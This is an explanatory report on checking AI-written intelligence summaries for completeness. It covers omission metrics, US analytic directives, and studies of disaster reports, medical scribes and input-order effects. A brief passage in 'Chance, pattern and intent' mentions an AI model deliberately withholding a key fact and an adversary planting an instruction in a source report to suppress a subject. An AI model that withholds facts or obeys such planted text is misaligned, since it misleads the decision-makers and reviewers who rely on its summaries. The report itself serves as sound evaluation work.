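# Checking machine-written intelligence summaries for completeness against the source reports

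## What it means for an intelligence summary to be complete

An intelligence summary condenses a larger body of reporting for someone who has to make a decision. The reporting may include a case officer's account of a meeting with a recruited source, a description of satellite photographs, the transcript of an intercepted call or a translated news item. Analysts have long written these summaries themselves, but agencies now use language models, AI systems that produce text, for part of this work. A reader who receives only the summary cannot see what the model left out. Checking the summary for completeness means comparing it with the source reports to see whether it omits any important fact.

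### From source report to decision-maker

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says in *AI and Expertise* that intelligence is fundamentally a delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so an intelligence service gathers the information and does much of the interpretation on the policymaker's behalf. A machine-written summary adds another delegation inside the service.

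Collectors write source reports, each a single item of original reporting. Search or filtering software selects the reports that match a topic. The model receives their text with written instructions, called the prompt, and produces a summary. An analyst may edit the summary and a reviewer may approve it before it goes to the reader. A fact can be lost at any of these points, and the reader sees the same gap whether the filter excluded the report or the model received it and left out the crucial line.

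### Use by US agencies in 2026

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Defense One's wording allows that people may have been involved. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, which it says "may be" the first of its kind. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, describes the report as fully autonomous. Defense One's account of the speech doesn't give the report's subject, sources or readers, so an outsider cannot tell whether it condensed hundreds of source reports or a handful, or whether anyone checked it for omissions.

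Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the CIA's analytic platforms would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. Semafor reported that they would be in all of those platforms within two years. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reported that by 8 September he was saying the CIA was already giving officers advanced models. The closest public description of machine summarising at the agency is in The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. It describes OSIRIS, a platform that uses language models to condense large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts question it through a chatbot. The article also claims that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal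 human involvement.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, President Trump directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". He also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. A policy on governing AI in national security systems is due within 90 days, and officials must submit standard test methods within 120 days, though they need publish them only "where appropriate". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum keeps the previous policy's language on human accountability but drops its multi-layered reviews before deployment. The memorandum does not mention summaries, but it defines reliability as a system's ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". That definition can't be applied to a summariser until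 someone specifies what a summary must include.

### Omission, coverage and faithfulness

A *key item* is a fact in the source reports that could change the reader's decision. Researchers who evaluate summaries often call such a fact a nugget. An *omission* is a key item that is in the source reports and not in the summary. *Coverage*, which some researchers call recall or completeness, is the share of key items that the summary carries:

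coverage = key items in the summary ÷ key items in the source reports

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source reports support what the summary states. Evaluators often express it as a share too, dividing the supported statements by all the statements in the summary. Coverage is a share of the key items in the reports and faithfulness is a share of the statements in the summary, so neither number constrains the other. A summary with a single supported sentence can be perfectly faithful but nearly useless, and a summary that includes every key item has full coverage even if it also contains five invented claims.

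Suppose 400 source reports arrive in one day and contain 20 key items, each in only one report. A model condenses them into a summary that cites 60 reports and includes 16 of the key items. The other four are in the 340 reports it does not cite. Coverage is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80, even if every sentence in the summary is true and every citation is correct.

This summary is reasonably good. Sixty reports picked at random from the 400 would contain three of the 20 key items on average (20 × 60 ÷ 400), so the model selected far better than chance. Leaving out the other reports also looks harmless, because only one in 85 of them holds a key item, and a reader who checked a dozen would most likely find none.

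The example is artificial in two ways. First, it puts each item in only one report. This is the hard case, because important events often appear in several reports, which gives a summariser more chances to catch them. Second, it stipulates that there are 20 items to find. The reader of a real summary would see 16 items and couldn't tell from the summary how many it should have included.

### Complete for which question?

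A summary is meant to leave things out. At one page each, the 400 reports in the example would make a thick book, and the reader may have ten minutes. According to *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, intelligence services today are limited less by what they can collect than by what they can prioritise, interpret and act on in time. In the example, 380 of the 400 reports contain no key item, so a summary could ignore those 380 and still be complete.

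Which facts count as key depends on the question. A report of fuel lorries gathering at a military airfield is a key item for a commander who wants to know whether an attack is likely this week, but irrelevant to an official who follows the same country's grain exports. The same summary might have coverage of 0.80 for the commander and 0.30 for the official, because their questions produce different lists of key items to divide by. A summary can therefore be called complete only for a particular reader and decision.

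In principle the reader sets that requirement. US intelligence agencies call their readers customers, and Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analytic offices to keep up with their customers' activities and with "intelligence requirements and priorities". The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies. In practice somebody has to turn the customer's question into a prompt, and the prompt is the only version of the requirement that the model receives. An instruction to summarise the day's reporting on a country gives the model a topic but doesn't tell it what decision the customer faces. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, recommends that analysts describe the prompts they used. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence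 Cycle* (2026), Suitor, an engineer at the vendor Legion Intelligence, wants the original customer question and its open gaps passed on with the product at every handover. He has systems to sell, but his recommendation is sound because a reviewer who does not know the question cannot say what is missing.

Intelligence exists partly to warn of things nobody thought to ask about, and a standard tied to a stated question might allow a summary to omit them. A broad standing requirement, such as reporting anything that points to an attack on our forces, reduces this risk. So does defining a key item by its bearing on the reader's decision rather than by the wording of the question. Both require judgment, so two competent analysts may draw up different lists of key items from the same 400 reports, and any coverage figure will depend on whose list is used.

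### What Directive 203 asks for

Directive 203, which governs US analytic products, took its present form in 2015 and has since been amended. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine detailed tradecraft standards. A few of its provisions come close to requiring completeness. Analysis should be "informed by all relevant information available". Analysts should acknowledge significant supporting and contrary information that affects their judgments, and should present all the judgments that would be useful to customers. These requirements apply in a way that suits each product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, so completeness under the directive is relative.

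The directive requires the analysis to be "informed by" information, and a person who read all 400 reports and mentioned 60 may well satisfy that. If a model processed the 400 and the analyst read only the model's summary, it is unclear who was informed by what, and the directive has no provision on AI that would settle this. The clause on contrary information comes closest to a rule against omission, but it covers only facts that bear on a judgment the product makes, so it does not cover a fact about a subject the summary never raises.

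The directive also requires analysts to address critical information gaps, meaning information the agencies have not collected. It does not define omissions, where the agency holds a fact but the reader does not get it, or provide a way to measure them. It uses the word "completeness" only to describe the underlying sources. Each agency must evaluate its own products against the standards, but no provision requires the evaluator to read the reports that a product left out. Ellis's plan for AI tools that compare drafts with tradecraft standards would therefore not ensure completeness, because a tool that made the comparison perfectly could approve the summary in the example without checking the 340 uncited reports.

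### Why an omission leaves nothing to inspect

A reader can catch a false sentence by opening the cited report, asking the analyst, or noticing that it contradicts something earlier in the summary. An omission is harder to catch because there is no sentence to doubt, and the summary reads just as smoothly with four key items missing as with none missing.

To check the example summary for faithfulness, a reviewer needs only the summary and the 60 reports it cites. To find omissions, the reviewer also has to go through the other 340 reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Suitor observes that an analyst who pastes text into an AI system knows what was left out of that text, while the reviewer does not. When a model chooses among 400 reports by itself, the analyst doesn't know what was left out either.

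The Cipher Brief's opinion article *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI tools record each step of an analysis in a searchable, auditable log, since the alternatives an analyst weighed are usually left out of the finished document. Such a log could help by showing which reports the model opened, but someone would still have to judge whether the unopened ones mattered.

Omissions are also hard to learn from. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said on 30 June that the agency would take "smart risks" with new technology and correct its course as it went, according to the CIA's text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026). That approach works for errors that people readily notice. They may notice a missing fact only after the event it pointed to has happened, if they connect the two at all.

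### Chance, pattern and intent

A summary may omit a key item by chance. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may include a fact on one run and drop it on the next. A model may also tend to omit the same kind of fact each time, perhaps a report with no corroboration or one that contradicts the rest. Or the omission may be deliberate. Someone with access to the system could instruct the model to leave out a subject, an adversary could hide such an instruction in a source report, or the model itself could withhold the fact. Researchers have begun to run experiments to test this last possibility.

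People in the profession have argued that omissions follow a regular pattern, though this has not yet been measured. Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, warns that generative AI may drive analysts towards the most common interpretations, and that products become a synthesis of whatever the AI treats as the most crucial arguments. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson argues more generally that digital analytic platforms which reward speed and legibility have selection effects. He describes the resulting pressures as "structural rather than intentional" and argues that they rarely show up as immediate error. If Pfaff and Edmondson are right, summaries will tend to omit odd, single-source reports, which are often the ones that matter for warning.

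The White House memorandum contains one safeguard relevant to intent. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers outside tampering but not a tendency the model already had when the agency bought it.

A single summary doesn't show which cause led to an omission, but the cause determines which checks can work. Suppose the model in the example drops each key item with a probability of one in five, independently on each run. Two summaries of the same reports would then both omit a given item only once in 25 cases, and together they would include 19.2 of the 20 items on average. If the model instead drops the same four items every time because of some feature of those items, a second run recovers none of them. If someone is suppressing a particular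 subject, a test that uses only items on other subjects will not detect the suppression.

### Five checks

Five methods are available for finding omissions, or at least for estimating how many there are.

1. With *source-linked claims*, each sentence in the summary points to the report or passage it rests on, so that a reader can open it.
2. For a *coverage score*, evaluators draw up a fact list from the source reports alone and count how many of its facts the summary carries.
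3. With *planted items*, a tester puts a key item into the source reports and looks to see whether it reaches the summary.
4. In a *sampling audit*, a person reads a random part of the source reports and looks for key items that the summary lacks.
5. In a *comparison between models*, different models summarise the same reports, and an item that turns up in one summary and not in another marks a possible omission.

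In each of these, people can judge the summary themselves or use an *AI judge*, a language model that assesses another model's summary. An AI judge saves time but, like the model that wrote the summary, may miss things.

Two numbers describe how well a check works on whole summaries. The *detection rate* is the share of summaries with an omission that the check flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of complete summaries that it wrongly flags. Judging a check requires both, because a check that flagged every summary would have a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

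## What machine summaries leave out: studies of intelligence reporting and of systems in use

No intelligence agency appears to have published a count of the key items its machine-written summaries omit. The closest public evidence comes from disaster reporting, which does a similar job, and from a few small studies of analysts. The fullest counts come from medicine, where researchers can compare a summary with a transcript of everything the doctor and patient said.

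### Situation reports by machines and by aid agencies

A situation report gives the people running an emergency response a dated account of needs, actions, gaps and key figures. Like a daily intelligence summary, it condenses a large amount of information for a reader who has to act. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 situation reports by humanitarian organisations with 261 by language models. The reports covered five disasters: Cyclone Idai in 2019, Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake in 2017, and the Kerala floods in 2018. Many of the organisations' reports came from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports from tweets, using up to 400 of that day's posts per report.

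Kumar used 56 professional reports on Idai to decide what a complete report should contain. A language model labelled the types of information in each report, software grouped similar labels, and Kumar merged the 25 most widespread groups into 15 categories, or slots. The slots include casualties, displacement, food, funding and access constraints, and one holds the report's own date, issuing organisation and number. An AI judge then marked each slot in each report as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1), and the report's completeness score was the average over the slots.

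On Idai, the machines at best tied with the professionals. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best machine set-up scored 0.827 and the professionals 0.821, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Three other AI judges scored the professionals higher. The judges also saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which handicapped the professionals because more than half of their reports on the three main disasters (Idai, Irma and Maria) were longer than that. When Gemini re-read 12 of these longer reports in full, their scores rose by 0.056 on average, about nine times the machines' lead.

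Both the professional and the machine reports left things out. The professional reports on Irma and Maria, which weren't used to build the list of slots, scored only 0.71 to 0.76, and short products such as snapshots aren't meant to fill every slot. The machine reports fell short most consistently on their own provenance: the date, the issuing organisation, the update number and the authority behind them. They scored 0.20 to 0.46 below the professional reports on that slot in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge. The gap on displacement was less consistent. One judge scored the machine reports 0.29 below the professional ones on Idai but slightly above them on Irma, so anyone studying Idai alone would have mistaken a feature of one disaster for a general weakness.

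The machine reports did much worse on figures. Kumar extracted the figures from each report with a pattern-matching program and compared them with the official reports of the same day. On Idai, Irma and Maria the machine reports reproduced 11.0%, 5.4% and 8.9% of the official figures. For deaths, injuries and missing people the shares were 33.0%, 52.1% and 12.5%. But 85% to 90% of the figures in the machine reports also appeared in that day's tweets, so the models had mostly repeated what they were given. Most of the official figures were missing from the tweets. Exact matching found 14% to 20% of them somewhere in the stream, and even that is too high, because 21 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked by hand were coincidences.

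This explains how a report can look complete without being grounded in the official record. A casualty section looks just as complete with a number from a tweet as with the official toll. The choice of inputs also limits what the study can show about omission, because it kept most of these figures from reaching the models. A better model could not have recovered them, and checking each summary against its own inputs would have found little wrong.

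The slot list has no slot for how a report hedges an unconfirmed figure, because the labels for hedging were scattered over several small groups and none made the top 25. Groups containing 57% of all the labels were never reviewed. The gap would matter more in intelligence, where a summary that drops the word "unconfirmed" may change what the reader does next, so an intelligence version would need a slot for hedging.

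Kumar also tested BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely two texts match in meaning. For the three main disasters, machine reports that scored closer to the professional ones tended to fill fewer slots, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.47. Length explains some of this, but it's still a reason for caution with the studies below that rely on BERTScore.

### What analysts remember, and what they add

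*Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025) used a different standard for what a summary should contain, namely what analysts remembered of the full document one day later. The study comes from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research centre at North Carolina State University that works with US intelligence agencies. The content of automatic summaries was comparable to what the analysts remembered, but the researchers concluded that the method would probably need changes before it could evaluate a varied set of summaries.

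This standard is attractive because whatever the analysts remember serves as the list of key items, so nobody has to draw one up. But people forget details, and a detail that nobody remembers the next day, such as a vehicle registration, may matter a month later.

In the study's second comparison, analysts who had read full texts recalled more details, while those who had read summaries more often combined the material into broad statements about several documents. If analysts need details to notice that a new report contradicts an old one, those who read summaries may be less able to notice it. Because this was a feasibility study, it gives better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

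Older work mostly tested whether machine summaries were useful. In 1998 the US government's TIPSTER programme ran the SUMMAC evaluation, in which people judged from a summary whether the original document was relevant to a topic. The evaluators also counted how many questions about the topic could be answered from each summary, an early measure of coverage. Each summary condensed a single document, and most systems copied sentences from it, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would choose among hundreds of reports.

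In *SMARTBOOK*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten analysts with government or military experience, then built a system that drafts situation reports from news articles. An expert analyst who edited the drafts to an acceptable standard removed less than 2.5% of the text, but removals only measure what was wrong or superfluous. Most of the editing effort went into adding evidence, which is closer to a measure of what the drafts lacked. It still isn't a count of omissions, because an analyst can add support for a claim without restoring a missing key item.

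*Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking* (Tang, Krokos and colleagues, 2024) scored summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o against a 33-point answer key. The model received 40 documents from a fictional intelligence case about a coordinated attack, of which only 23 were relevant, and the key covered the who, when, where and what of the plot. Over ten runs, the plain summary averaged 34.4% of the points. Eight people in an earlier study had averaged 58%, or 19 points, with a range from 11 to 29.

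The researchers then told the model which documents were relevant, which raised the average to 45.5%. Sorting those documents into groups raised it to 65.2%, and adding group names, highlights and notes raised it to 84.2%. The model had the text of every document from the start, so it missed much of the plot because it failed to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones and to connect them. However, the researchers built the groups from the answer key, so the 84.2% reflects near-perfect guidance. GPT-4o was both the model tested and the grader, and newer models have long since replaced it.

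### What the review of open-source intelligence found missing

Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies in July 2026. They found plenty of work on collecting and analysing open-source material but little on verification, reporting, dissemination or decision support. More than 20 studies raised concerns about hallucination, meaning content that the sources don't support. Only one measured the hallucination rate from end to end in an open-source intelligence system, and it reported 4% under conditions that the reviewers call favourable and impossible to reproduce.

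The reviewers found no shared benchmark for comparing systems and no adversarial tests of the systems that choose their own tools. They chose the studies partly by expert judgment, so another team might find a few more. Even a well-measured hallucination rate would not show how much of the source reports a summary leaves out.

Results in the review also depended heavily on the type of test. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o answered 91.25% correctly, compared with an average of 72.24% for human experts. In a test modelled on analysts' work, which involved sorting raw reports, running searches and writing a report, no model met a standard that analysts would accept for report quality or for describing complex threat actors.

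### Medical scribes: counting omissions in products on the market

An AI medical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which a clinician then signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collect the results of earlier audits. Biro and colleagues had junior doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial products, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated consultations to five products and found that 76.3% of errors were omissions. Kernberg and colleagues put the share at 86.3%, though they gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a deployed scribe.

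These percentages are shares of errors, not of facts. Suppose a consultation contains 30 key facts and the note's only error is leaving one out. Omissions are then 100% of the errors, but coverage is 29 ÷ 30, or 0.97. Asgari and colleagues, in work with ties to a vendor, used a denominator closer to the one for coverage. The doctors in their study found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences and hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences.

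Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. A language model searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3%). Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. In one case the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Two clinicians separately reviewed samples of the findings and upheld 32 of 33.

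To test how much the counting method affects the error count, the researchers had one of the models review 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 possible errors, under two instructions. Under the strict instruction, to refute a finding if that was at all defensible, the model kept 9.3% of the possible errors, and 27.8% of the notes had at least one failure. Under the other, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, it kept 79.0%, and 96.5% of the notes had at least one failure. A model from another developer, given the same notes and the strict instruction, flagged 54.8% of them.

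Fox and colleagues argue that differences of this kind are large enough to produce the spread between published audits. Their own experiment only partly supports this for the share of omissions, which ranged from 22% to 34% of the findings across the four review standards they compared, still far below 54%. The search stage may explain more of the gap. Only one of its eleven targeted searches looked for omissions, and that search produced 22% of the errors sent to review. The researchers did not measure how much the search stage affects the count.

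On strict review, the panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and values but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but confirming an omission also means deciding whether the fact belonged in the note. Another model pass examined 40 rejected omissions and attributed 17 rejections to the fact being immaterial, nine to the note not requiring it, and ten to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. It judged three rejections to be mistakes, and in the last case the transcript had never contained the fact. Most of these rejections therefore depended on what counts as a key item, which two intelligence analysts may also judge differently.

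Rates are easier to compare when they share a denominator. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians who reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported omissions in 18% of them, close to the 15.4% in the census. The similarity may be partly due to chance, since the reviewers and their standards differed. If a vendor tells an agency that 5% of its summaries have an omission, the agency should ask what instructions the reviewers were given.

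People also leave facts out of summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether AI judges can spot missing facts, but it also checks 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the collection of British consultations, missing facts made up 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies of all grades. An omission rate for machine summaries therefore means little without a rate for human summaries of the same material, measured in the same way.

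### Position, order and speaker

Some of the scribes' omissions followed a pattern. In 22 consultations, one product left out the diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud, and it did so in both of its note formats. None of these omissions came from the other two products. Studies of summaries that combine texts by many authors have found other patterns, which depend on a text's position in the input and its author.

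Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models each summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. They then gave each summary to another model, Qwen3, to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared the reconstructions with the original speeches using BERTScore. If a summary left out a speaker, there was nothing to reconstruct and the score was zero. Three human annotators checked a sample of 30 reconstructions and rated 96% of them accurate.

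Speaking order mattered most. When the models received a whole debate at once, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the middle speakers entirely, while the Claude models represented early speakers best. The regression coefficients for Sonnet 4 imply a score of about 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for a speaker halfway through and 0.22 for the last. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40. Cunningham and colleagues say in one place that GPT-5 shows no order effect and in another that it does. Its coefficients show a mild penalty for speaking later and no significant dip in the middle.

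Adding an instruction to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly change the order effect, but changing the procedure did. In the more elaborate version, the model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined these summaries heading by heading and used the result to write the final summary. For Sonnet 4, the implied scores became 0.38, 0.26 and 0.28, so the middle speaker's score rose and the first speaker's fell.

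Phi-4 represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others, but this became measurable only when the step-by-step procedures reduced the order effect. Before that, the model had ignored too many speakers of every party. The Claude models showed the same pattern. The parties differed mainly in how much of their speeches reached the summary, with less sign of distortion. Speakers of languages with little text online were also represented less well, even when the models worked from official English translations. The researchers suspect that some of those translations, which often passed through a third language, had already lost content. An agency that summarises translated intercepts could have the same problem.

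Rapporteurs and party-group speakers usually come early in a parliamentary debate, so part of the penalty for speaking in the middle might reflect what the middle speakers said rather than their position. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) avoided this problem by rearranging the same texts. It used 120 news articles about abortion, grouped into 40 sets of one supportive, one neutral and one opposed article of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders.

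Summaries most closely resembled whichever article came first. Its BERTScore was on average 0.02 to 0.04 higher than those of the articles in second and third position, which did not differ from each other. Measures of shared wording and factual support showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The effect on BERTScore is small, and a similarity score does not show whether any particular fact is missing. But because the articles stayed the same, their order must have caused the difference. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that 5.94% of summaries similarly favoured the beginning of a single text, though the models they tested are now old.

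### Why a pattern is worse than chance for a daily reader

If a development appears in the source reports on five consecutive days, the model that drops one key item in five at random will omit it from all five summaries once in 3,125 cases (0.2 to the fifth power). The reader will almost certainly learn of it, perhaps a day late.

A model that drops half of the key items in the middle third of its input and one in twenty elsewhere would still have an average coverage of 0.80 if key items are spread evenly. But if software sorts the reports by region every morning, one region may always land in the middle third. A development reported there on five days would be left out all five times in one of 32 cases, about a hundred times as often as if the model dropped every item at the same one-in-five rate. The overall coverage score would not show this difference.

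When a summary omits the start of a development by chance, a later summary often mentions the development, and the reader can ask about it. Systematic omissions tend to remove the later mentions too. The affected region then looks quiet, and a warning analyst may take this as evidence that nothing is happening there.

Shuffling the reports each day is a simple partial remedy for order effects. The region in the example then moves in and out of the neglected third, and the chance of missing it five days in a row falls back to one in 3,125. Shuffling won't help with a bias tied to the language, the author or the type of fact, because those don't change with the report's position. It also won't help much with a key item that appears in one report on one day, which is still lost one time in five.

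### How far these results carry over

Intelligence reporting usually involves many short reports that may contradict each other, and a few items among them are critical. Each study shares some of these features.

| Study | Many short inputs | Contradiction | Rare critical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Up to 400 tweets per report | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tang and colleagues | 40 documents | Not measured | Partly: 23 of 40 documents relevant |
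| Fox and colleagues | No, one consultation at a time | Only within a conversation | No, many relevant facts per consultation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 25 speeches per debate | Yes, between political opponents | No, every speaker counts equally |
| Ma | Three articles | Yes, between opposed articles | No |

The order effect probably transfers best, since it appeared in both debates and news articles and depends on where a text sits in the input. GPT-5 showed far less of it than Sonnet 4, so an agency would have to measure its size on its own model with its own reports. The parliamentary study also treats equal representation as the goal, whereas a good intelligence summary leaves out most reports. A low score for a speaker in the middle is unfair to that speaker, but it is an omission in the intelligence sense only if the speech contained a key item.

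The evidence on contradiction is thinner. The debate and news studies put opposing texts side by side, but they measured how closely summaries resembled each text, which doesn't establish whether a reader would learn that the sources disagree. In one close parallel from the medical census, a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but two products recorded the splint as fitted. All such findings came from that one consultation, so they don't show how often the error occurs. Intelligence services also correct and withdraw reports, and a summary that repeated the original claim without the correction would misrepresent the set, even though it matched one report.

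These studies' largest gap is in testing for rare critical items. None of them hid a single decisive report among several hundred routine ones and then looked for it in the summary. More than half of the documents in the fictional case were relevant, and a medical consultation contains many facts that belong in the note. By contrast, in the earlier example of 400 source reports, only one report in 20 held a key item.

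## Links from claims to sources: experiments on what readers check

US intelligence analysts already have to cite their sources, so source links are probably the first check an agency will apply to a machine-written summary. Whether the links help readers find omissions depends on where they lead and how many readers follow them.

### How a sentence gets its link

A model can write the links itself. *SummShaper*, by Harrison, Evans and colleagues, describes SumSifter, a prototype in which the model does this. They built it at a 2024 summer programme of the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, the research centre behind the study of analysts' memories. The software numbers every sentence of the source document, and the model gives the relevant numbers with its summary. The analyst reads the summary beside the document and can click a link to scroll to the right line. The team's next prototype,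 also called SummShaper, links summaries of several documents to their sources. It lets the analyst select a passage in a source and add it to the summary, so an analyst who finds an omission can repair it immediately.

The same model writes the claim and the link, so it can get both wrong. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had two models summarise the top five results of ten searches in a social-science catalogue and cite each result. Llama 4 Scout, an open model, gave wrong or invented study numbers four times.

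The alternative is to match sentences to passages after the model has finished writing. A team from the Center for Computing Sciences at IDA, a non-profit that does research for the US government, used this method at TREC, the US standards institute's annual evaluation of search and summarising systems. *Team IDACCS at TREC 2025*, by Conroy, Green and colleagues, describes the system. In its main version, a search tool picks 30 documents in each language from more than four million news articles, and a second model keeps the ten best. A conventional program copies out their most informative sentences, and a language model condenses or paraphrases them.

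The team's "blame" method adds the links only after that. It turns sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with more similar meanings, and links each summary sentence to the source text with the closest embedding. This works better when the model paraphrases copied sentences than when it writes freely. But a close match only shows that a passage resembles the claim, so if two reports describe the same convoy and disagree about its size, the link might lead to the wrong one.

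Both methods start from a sentence in the summary, so neither produces a link to a report that the summary ignores.

### What Directive 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206) sets the rules for citing sources. The current version dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives. It applies to the types of product that the agencies designate. Analysts must add a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment, estimate or confidence level depends on one. The endnote must identify the source precisely enough for a reader to retrieve it, and should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. In a crisis, an office may send the product out first and supply the sourcing within 30 days.

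A standard issued in December 2024 adds rules for citing open-source and commercial information, including services powered by AI, as Federal News Network reported.

Under these rules an office must account for the sources its analysis depends on, but not for the ones it read and set aside. Directive 206 discourages a full account, telling analysts to avoid "exhaustive source listings", a phrase repeated in ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017). Analysts may add references to background material, but not solely to show how widely they looked. The directive also strongly encourages a source summary statement, a short account of the sources' strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most and where they conflict. That statement might warn a reader that a summary rests on thin reporting, but it doesn't cover the reports left out.

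The restriction makes sense for the reader, who has ten minutes and doesn't need 340 extra endnotes. But it applies only to the finished product, so an office could still keep a full list of unused reports as a working file for its reviewers.

### Correct links and a coverage of 0.80

The example summary from the start includes 16 of 20 key items, so its coverage is 0.80. That holds even if every link is correct, because the four missing items are in the 340 reports that no link leads to.

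If someone now deletes half of the sentences that carry key items, coverage falls to 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, but every remaining link is still correct. If one of the deleted sentences had contained a faulty link, the link score would have improved. An agency that chose a summariser only by the accuracy of its citations could end up with the one that writes the least. In one TREC track, the IDA team's links scored about 75%, but its content score stayed below 0.4.

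### The list of reports that no claim cites

Links are more useful for finding omissions when a reviewer uses them to list the reports that the summary doesn't cite. Software can make this list by removing every cited report from the list of all reports that arrived. This takes almost no computation and needs no AI judge.

Checking a summary's citation numbers against the list of sources works very well when there are only a handful of sources. Schott and colleagues instructed both of their models to mention all five search results, but the three researchers who rated the summaries found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini left out one or more results in two of its ten. Readers could have spotted these omissions without opening the sources, by checking whether each number from 1 to 5 was cited.

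The example summary leaves a list of 340 uncited reports. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need more than 11 hours to read them all to find four key items. A reviewer without that much time can still count the uncited reports by region. Suppose 50 of the 400 reports concern one region. The summary cites 15% of all the reports, so a selection that ignored region would include seven or eight of those 50, and would omit all of them only about once in 6,000 tries. If all 50 are on the uncited list, the region may have had a quiet day or the model may be overlooking it, and in either case the reviewer knows where to start reading. Counting would also help with the order effects described earlier, where one region's reports might fall in the neglected middle of the input every morning.

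The list of uncited reports can't reveal an item that the model dropped from a report it did cite. For example, a report might say that a frigate left port on Tuesday and, in its last line, that the crew had loaded live missiles. If the summary cites the report for the departure but omits the missiles, the report won't appear on the list. If the model dropped two of the four missing items this way, a reviewer who read all 340 uncited reports without error could raise coverage only from 0.80 to 0.90. Listing uncited sentences instead would include the line about the missiles, but at 20 sentences a report, the 60 cited reports alone contain 1,200 sentences.

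Errors in the links also cause errors in the list. For example, a wrong link to a report takes that report off the list even though the summary didn't use it. The list also has to start from everything that arrived, because a list of only the documents the model received would miss those the search software had already filtered out, which in the IDA system was almost the whole collection. One of the analysts who tried SumSifter asked to see which sections a search step had retrieved and why, which would show some of that filtering.

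### How often readers look further

Schott and colleagues also measured how people use summaries. Thirty participants (10 social scientists and 20 students) each searched the catalogue for ten minutes with AI summaries at the top of the results and for ten minutes without them. The screen showed the first four lines of each summary, about half of it, and participants could click to see the rest.

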